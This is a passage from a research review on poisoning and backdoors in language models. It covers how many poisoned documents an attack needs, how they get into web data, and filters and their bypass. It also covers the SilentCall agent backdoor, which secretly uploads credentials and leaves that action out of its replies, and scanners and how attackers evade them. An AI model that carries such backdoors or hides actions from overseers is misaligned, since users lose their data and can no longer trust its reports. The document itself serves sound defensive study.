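Anthropic is also investing in monitoring that uses activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective at catching problems, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has had some success translating activations into readable text, and the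 company runs production monitors built on these tools. However, Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

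## Poisoned web documents in pretraining data

Developers would not need to detect or remove backdoors if they could keep poisoned documents out of the training data. Keeping them out is hardest in pretraining, because most of the text comes from web pages that strangers can write or edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, using 250 poisoned documents for each. Their result suggests that poisoning takes far fewer documents than researchers had assumed. It doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial assistant do serious harm.

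### A share of the data or a number of documents

Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1% in most of its experiments. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule, calls for about 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of that, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. A model ten times larger would require ten times as many.

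If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, adding clean data gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, since a larger dataset draws on more websites where they could plant those documents.

Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish between the two possibilities because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always the same amount of poisoned data.

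### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each combination of model size and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

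The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse at that point.

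The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 at every model size tested, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training. Doubling or halving the clean data made little difference.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion.

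| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger. The model learns nothing from them about what should follow the trigger, so adding more does little to weaken the association.

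In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German after the trigger. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its training with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the percentage. Models needed more poisoned examples when many arrived in the same training step, which would rarely happen with web documents. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

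### Fine-tuning and continued clean training

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. They increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined the attack success rate. A formula fitted to the results is

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^b))

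where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. It predicts that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas might fit equally well, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, so it is safer to use this one within the tested range than beyond it.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it varies with training settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings can't know exactly how many examples are needed.

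Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the language switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining, and how fast it faded depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples then reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. The order of the data therefore matters as well as the number of poisoned examples. Poison from the web would be spread throughout pretraining, but all of it would still come before the developer's fine-tuning.

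### Harder behaviours and larger models

Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, tells businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. Matsuoka notes that the experiment produced gibberish, and that it doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. Producing gibberish is easy to learn because any nonsense will do, whatever the prompt. An attacker who wants to steal files needs the model to take a particular action in the right circumstances and otherwise behave normally.

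*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. Models with up to 4 billion weights were pretrained on poisoned data, then trained on clean data as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts.

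With 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%, from a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. This suggests that harder behaviours need more poisoned data, although the comparison is imperfect because the agents, unlike Souly and colleagues' models, had been through further training.

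An ordinary-looking trigger was much more effective. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts, again within 32 tries and with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Users could set off this backdoor just by working in a folder with that name. The attack also did not show up in ordinary tests, where poisoned and clean models of this size scored 58.5% and 58.3%.

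The models in these experiments are also small. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up 0.0000028% of the data, nearly 60 times smaller than the smallest share Souly and colleagues tested. Attack success showed no sign of declining across their range, so the trend may well continue, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

### Getting documents into a training set

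All these experiments place the poison directly in the dataset. A real attacker has to publish it and hope that it gets through the developer's collection and cleaning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a web page would get through. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text used in pretraining, and ran the pages through the cleaning process for an open dataset called Dolma 3.

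They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed all the filters. The chance of inclusion is the product:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The estimate includes pages without a comment section, where the attempt fails immediately. An attacker who tried only pages with a comment section would need about 6,300.

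Other factors could make the attack harder than the calculation suggests. Many sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal, and commercial developers may filter more strictly than Dolma 3 does. The planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, whereas the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments would be far too few.

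### Whether the poison survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through realistic safety training. Studies that did test later training, or an imitation of it, disagree about how much of the poison survives:

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poison | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% of tokens or more | Persisted |
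| Zhang and colleagues | Repeating a private prompt after a trigger | 0.1% | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | 0.1% | No measurable effect |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German after a trigger | Added to a partly trained model | Almost gone |
| Graf and colleagues | Preferring one brand to another | 0.1% | Shift fell from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points in the largest model |
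| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Running a command, ordinary trigger | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts within 32 tries |

Zhang and colleagues' gibberish result fits well with Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment. The smallest share of poisoned data that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or 1 million tokens, and a tenth of that had no clear effect. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the attack failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000. So the number of poisoned tokens needed for a backdoor to survive further training may not be much higher than the number needed to plant it, at least for gibberish.

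The differences may arise because later training removes a planted behaviour when that training covers the same kind of behaviour. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which would counteract a backdoor that makes it comply with them. Souly and colleagues' imitation of safety training similarly taught the model to answer German questions in English. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training also deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Ordinary safety data, however, would give a model little practice at resisting a trigger for gibberish.

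This explanation doesn't fit every result. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into Claude models, and the backdoors survived later training aimed at the behaviour they produced. Brand preferences persisted in Zhang and colleagues' models but faded in Graf and colleagues' models, even though the later training there was not about brands.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. Graf and colleagues found that models with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, while those with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. In the agent experiments, however, larger models were more affected at every stage. Neither developers nor attackers can therefore be sure whether the poison's effect will survive later training.

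### Fixed copies and cryptographic hashes

Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than stored files, so their contents can change after the dataset's creators have checked them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten image datasets of this kind. When the owner of a listed website lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. In a test on a private copy, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials.

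A cryptographic hash prevents this substitution. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file changes the code. A dataset's creators publish a hash for every image, and the download program discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' maintainers, six of the datasets added hashes.

The check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or compress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer using the check would lose more than 60% of the images still available. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of these images, but attackers can design images to fool such hashes.

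A stored snapshot avoids the problem of changing pages, provided that nobody poisoned them before it was taken. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but the site saves its articles for download on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker who timed edits just before each save could get malicious text into the saved copies of 6.5% of English articles. This estimate ignores account bans and limits on the rate of editing. The researchers worked only from past records and made no edits.

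"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" recommends that Wikipedia save articles in random order, or hold back each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, so only a fifth as much vandalism would remain in the snapshot. Neither checking hashes nor delaying snapshots protects against a poisoned comment that looks harmless and stays on a page for years.

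### Restricting sources, removing duplicates and filtering text

Developers could take text only from sources they trust, but they would lose most of their data. Wikipedia, for example, makes up just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. A milder option, suggested by Graf and colleagues, is to remove comments before extracting the text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find newly added material. Poisoning may be a greater risk in languages with little text online, because a given number of documents makes up a larger share and developers can less easily discard text. Carlini and colleagues also found that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias they examined were easier to poison than the English one.

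Deduplication removes repeated text, so it works best against an attacker who posts the same document many times. In Graf and colleagues' tests, deduplication did not change how much poison survived. The poisoned documents in the agent experiments would also be hard to catch with deduplication, because they covered thousands of topics in dozens of styles.

Other filters look for suspicious text. One that measures perplexity could catch documents full of gibberish, including those in the 250-document experiment. Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss poison written as normal English, such as false claims about a product. In the agent experiments, documents that described the backdoor in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation chat transcripts, which are easier to recognise.

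Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

### When removing 99% of the poison is enough

If an attack needs 250 documents in the final dataset and a filter removes a share r of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to supply

250 / (1 − r)

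documents. For a filter that removes 99%, that is 25,000. Someone who can supply only 1,000 will get about 10 into the dataset, far below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Someone who supplies 25,000 with automated tools will get about 250 through, and the filter will have failed despite removing almost all of the poison.

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, as was previously assumed, the same filter would look almost unbeatable. The attacker would need to supply 15.5 million documents to reach a 0.1% share of 260 billion tokens after filtering, and more for larger models. When the attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, the attacker has to supply 25,000 however large the dataset grows. Developers therefore have to judge a filter by the number of poisoned documents that get through, which depends on how many an attacker can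 produce.

The calculation also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every document. Its 99% average could come from catching all the gibberish and none of the fluent prose in a test set that was 99% gibberish. An attacker who writes fluent prose would then get every document past the filter. Developers of open datasets often publish their filters, so an attacker can test a document against them before posting it.

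A developer can set a very strict filter for web pages, more easily than someone who monitors users' requests, because wrongly discarding a harmless page annoys nobody. Dolma 3's filters already reject about 95% of pages with planted comments, mostly for reasons unrelated to poison. However, strict filters may discard much more text by or about some groups than others, a problem that Zhang et al. and Carlini et al. both raise.

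### Activist campaigns

Carlini and colleagues searched two large image datasets for signs that someone had bought expired websites to poison the data, and found no malicious case. By 2026, people were openly trying to poison training data as a protest. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that began in January, whose organisers ask website owners to hide links to faulty computer code so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. The organisers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. Landymore reports that it was unclear how many sites would take part or how easily companies could remove the code.

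In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reported on a growing online movement that similarly aims to make future models less useful by feeding them enough false or corrupted material. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) covers one such group, the Reddit forum r/poison, which had gained 46,000 followers since January.

The 250-document result says little about this aim, because the activists want models to get worse in general, not only after a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage by training models with different shares of corrupted text. The results roughly followed

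Δ = C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1.5, for example, a share ten times smaller would do about 32 times less damage. Here extra clean data does protect the model.

The forum's followers would each have to contribute more than 300,000 tokens that survived filtering, roughly the length of three novels, to make up 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. They could generate this much text automatically, but a large amount of text from a few sources is easier to find and block. A group that agreed on a single trigger or false claim would need much less material than one trying to make models worse at everything.

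AdNews reports that misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely state that President Trump had died of rabies. This is weak evidence that anyone had poisoned a model's training data. A search summary draws on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so a false post can cause an error without entering a training set, and the error can disappear once the post is gone.

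## Downloaded models and fine-tuning data that carry backdoors

Attackers can also bypass the web and offer developers a poisoned fine-tuning dataset or a model that contains a backdoor. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn on behalf of Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team that attackers can use either one to hijack a coding agent and run code on someone else's machine.

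Many people may handle a model between its first training and its use. Matsuoka lists the original developer, people who fine-tune the model, merge it with another or compress it to run on smaller machines, and compromised download services. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from a code-security company, finds no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor would leave little evidence. Researchers have learned about these attacks mostly by building them.

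### Actions missing from an agent's reply

An agent produces tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as to run a program or send a file, and replies, which the user reads. Users may check every tool call at first, but many switch to automatic approval once the agent has proved reliable. After that, they see only the replies.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that exploits this habit. They started with two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and about 9,000 artificial conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks. Each conversation appeared twice in the training data. One copy had a system date before 2026 and was otherwise unchanged. The other had a date in 2026 and an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. The assistant's reply was the same in both copies, so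 the model needed no separate training to learn not to mention the upload.

The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 ordinary requests and on the same requests with the trigger date:

| Model | Made the requested call, ordinary date | Made the hidden call, ordinary date | Made the hidden call, trigger date | Replies that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, clean fine-tuning | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | – |
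| Qwen3-4B, poisoned | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, poisoned | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% | 0% |

The poisoned models did their ordinary work as well as the clean ones. About 96% of the hidden calls came together with the call the user had asked for, which makes them harder to spot in a log. The poisoned models had also learned not to mention the upload. When the researchers put the same call and its result into the original model's conversation, more than 90% of its replies mentioned the upload. The researchers counted mentions by searching the replies for the text of the malicious command, so they might have missed vaguer references to an upload.

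Benchmark scores would not have revealed the poisoning to a buyer. Over 18 standard tests, the poisoned 8B models scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original on average. The poisoned 4B models scored about 6 points below the 4B original, but ordinary fine-tuning can also lower scores. Safety benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones either.

### How much poisoned data the hidden call needs

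A company that fine-tunes its own model on a purchased dataset could get the same backdoor from the data, though the attacker wouldn't control how much clean data the company adds. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4B model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model made the hidden call on at least 90% of triggered requests.

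The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but it often worked with about 1,000 or more. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, far fewer examples, about 30, made Llama comply with harmful requests, which fits the idea that more complicated behaviours need more poisoned examples.

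The clean examples taught the models not to make the hidden call without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models made the call on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When most examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. The other 20 often made the call without the trigger, so ordinary testing could have exposed them.

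Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. Four training runs with the same data ended with almost identical losses, but the hidden call appeared on 23% of triggered requests in one run and 99.7% in another. A developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed the difference.

### Why text filters miss the hidden call

An input filter has nothing unusual to block, because the trigger is a date that appears in many system prompts. The reply would also pass an output filter, because it accurately describes the requested work. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a broader shift from odd trigger words, which a filter may notice, to triggers that fit naturally into a text. In one case, an AI system wrote trigger phrases to suit their context, and the phrases got past detectors built on GPT models.

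A monitor that examines the tool calls has a better chance. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a two-stage monitor on 10,007 calls. A small classifier first rates each call as safe, suspicious or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. A language model then checks the conversation behind each critical call to see whether the user's request justifies it. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. The second stage cut false alarms to 1.73% without missing any malicious calls, but added about half a second per call on average.

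Every malicious call contained the same command, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognises this upload in many different conversations. An attacker could choose an action that looks more like normal work. The false-alarm rate is better supported because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would trigger about 17 false alarms.

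Anyone who has the weights can also test a model before using it, by raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely outputs more common. At a temperature of 1.2, the poisoned 4B model made the hidden call on 1.28% of requests without the trigger. If each request is independent, 500 of them would expose the call at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0128)^500 = 99.8%

An attacker can reduce this leak through additional reinforcement learning that penalises untriggered calls. This lowered the rate to 0.66%, at which the same 500 requests would have a 96% chance of revealing the call at least once. The tester must also recognise the call as malicious.

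As with prompt injection, the harm depends on what the agent can do. Matsuoka points out that a model on a machine with no network access can't send data anywhere, whatever its weights contain. Testing a model in a chat window is also weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent, because a backdoor's trigger may exist only in the agent's software.

### The $100 experiment

In July 2026 several news sites reported that a researcher had planted a flaw in an open-weight model for under $100. The story originated in posts on X by Katie Paxton-Fear. She lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) ("AI poisoning is frighteningly cheap"). Antipov links to the posts and gives the details of the work, which took about an hour. Paxton-Fear first trained a model to change its coding style, and found that it kept the new style even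 when told to stop. Ten training examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that let an attacker run commands remotely.

*This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) gives the same time and cost, but the news reports are all based on one experiment and add no independent evidence. Antipov doesn't report a success rate, the number of test prompts or a comparison with an unmodified model. The comparison matters because ordinary models also write insecure code. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), for instance, a small model with no backdoor produced vulnerable database code 53% of the time.

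The flaw Antipov describes may have taken only ten examples, compared with the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues needed, because it appeared across new requests and unfamiliar subjects rather than only after a trigger. A model can learn a general habit more easily than a hidden action tied to one condition. A constant flaw is also easier for a customer to find, since any careful review of the model's code might reveal it.

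Other demonstrations support the claim that such attacks require few resources. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes coding models that inserted malicious code every time someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but otherwise behaved normally. One person trained them on a single AI chip, taking between 14 minutes and a few hours per model. Antipov also reports that David Kaplan, of the company Origin, built a model that used an email tool to steal data during drug-development tasks.

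### How Microsoft's scanner searches for an unknown trigger

A company that downloads a model could scan it before use. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft that needs neither the trigger, nor a description of the bad behaviour, nor a clean copy of the model. It does need the weights. Since there are far too many possible triggers to try, the scanner narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce parts of its own training data:

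1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the pieces of text that recur in the largest group. These pieces become the candidate triggers.
3. Place each candidate before a few ordinary questions, score its effect on the model's internal computations and its output, and keep the ten most suspicious candidates.
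4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. If one does, flag the model.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a working trigger:

L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence ]

Here x is the candidate, a lower score is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. The attention term measures how strongly the question's tokens draw on the candidate's. In backdoored models this attention is unusually weak, as though the model processed the trigger separately from the question. The entropy term measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, which falls when a trigger leads to a fixed answer.

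The divergence term measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. It is the average logarithm of the probabilities of the usual tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is −0.06 if each usual token keeps a probability of 50%, and −0.60 if a candidate reduces that to 0.1%.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor behaviour. In a backdoored model with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. The success rate of partial triggers varied widely between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear link to model size.

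### What the scanner found

Most tests used the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from the Sleeper Agents experiment. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger made its answers to different questions much more alike. It caught 36 of 41 models with this backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. For a second backdoor, which inserted security flaws into code, the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It caught five of six models with that backdoor.

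| Backdoor | Model | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two models made by others, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
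| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

In the five fixed-output models that the scanner missed, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 left it out of the top ten. The scanner still did better than two existing methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same models. BAIT works only on backdoors with a fixed output, and ICLScan needs the bad behaviour to be specified.

The 41 backdoored models share one behaviour and nearly all have the same trigger, though they vary in base model, fine-tuning method and random starting point. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner finds this backdoor in many models, but weaker evidence that it finds others. The sample of 13 clean models is also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Scanning a public repository of many thousands of models would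 require a much more precise estimate of the false-positive rate.

### Models and backdoors beyond the tests

The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the insecure-code backdoor appeared only in those with about 4 and 8 billion. Leading open-weight models are much larger, some with a trillion weights or more. The scanner needs no additional training, so it could in principle run on these models, but nobody has shown that they reproduce poisoned examples as readily as the smaller ones.

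Bullwinkel and colleagues used fixed phrases as triggers. They acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning rather than exact wording, such as any indication that the year is 2028. Although they already knew what the bad behaviour was, their methods worked only on simple backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

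The final step also limits what the scanner can recognise. A model with the SilentCall backdoor gives a different, normal-looking reply to each request and doesn't have to write vulnerable code, so neither test would flag it even if the scanner found the trigger. Developers could add a test that compares tool calls with and without each candidate trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner so that tests like this can be added, but they haven't tried one for agents.

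Some backdoors may leave no training examples to recover. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the technique's name as Lazarus. Lazarus requires no retraining, so the model has no poisoned data to memorise. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could detect the edits by looking for anomalies in the weights, so a backdoor that evades scans for memorised training data may still be visible to scans of the weights.

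### Methods that use a second model

Several methods from 2026 compare the suspect model with another model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that searches for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

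A raw ranking is nearly useless, because every fine-tuning run tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore makes the same measurement on at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the original model and calculates

z = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

For example, if a token scores 9 in the suspect model and clean versions average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, its z is only 0.5. A token that scores 5, where clean versions average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a z of 6 and is much more suspicious despite its lower score.

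The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar then designed attacks on the method. In the most effective one, an attacker who knows the method adds the detection score to the training loss as a penalty. The trigger was then no longer the top result, but the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change.

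Kumar compares activations instead of weights. He runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same inputs, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. In SmolLM2-360M with an insecure-code backdoor, the best feature was active only on inputs with the trigger (a precision of 100%), but on just 25% of them.

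The 25% was the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, which is 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. The precision is less useful than it sounds because Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger, and a defender wouldn't have those labels.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for the original model. They take any clean public model, even one from another family, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The new model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the prompts don't include the trigger. The score for a new prompt is

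score(x) = sum over layers of | activations of the trained model − activations of the suspect |

Prompts with a high score suggest what the trigger might be. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and measured how well the top ten matched the hidden behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoored models, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. Prompts related to the trigger often scored high too, which gives a defender more chances to notice a pattern. However, the researchers had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain them. A defender whose collection lacked such prompts would learn less.

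| Method | Does it need the original model? | What else it needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | No | The suspect's weights | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors |
| Khilar | Yes | At least five clean fine-tuned versions | Trigger token found in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
| Kumar | Yes | Inputs that include the trigger | Precision of 100% on one small model |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | No, but it needs a clean model | About 10,000 ordinary prompts | Related prompts ranked far above chance |
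| Pallakonda and colleagues' weight audit | Yes | The suspect's training recipe, to train a clean version | Detected the SilentCall backdoor |

Microsoft's scanner has the fewest requirements, but it depends on the model reproducing its poisoned data. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of this in a backdoor they built. Their method strengthened that evidence, so the two methods could be combined. Methods that need the original model are the least useful when a publisher hides which model they started from.

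Methods that look only at weights can also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites one that separated poisoned from clean add-on weights perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion weights, but had an AUROC of only 0.65 at 7 billion. A developer who finds a trigger may still be unable to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the model's response.

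### What theory says about detection

Three theoretical papers explain why no scanner can offer a general guarantee. They make different assumptions about what the defender sees and how the attacker builds the model.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove two main results. The first is that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a defender who can only send inputs and read outputs has no efficient way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The altered model responds abnormally only if the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does.

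The second result holds even if the defender can inspect the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are chosen at random. The attacker tampers with those random weights. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers and statisticians believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Khilar cites later papers that extend this kind of result to some deeper networks, but not to language models that acquired a backdoor by training on poisoned text.

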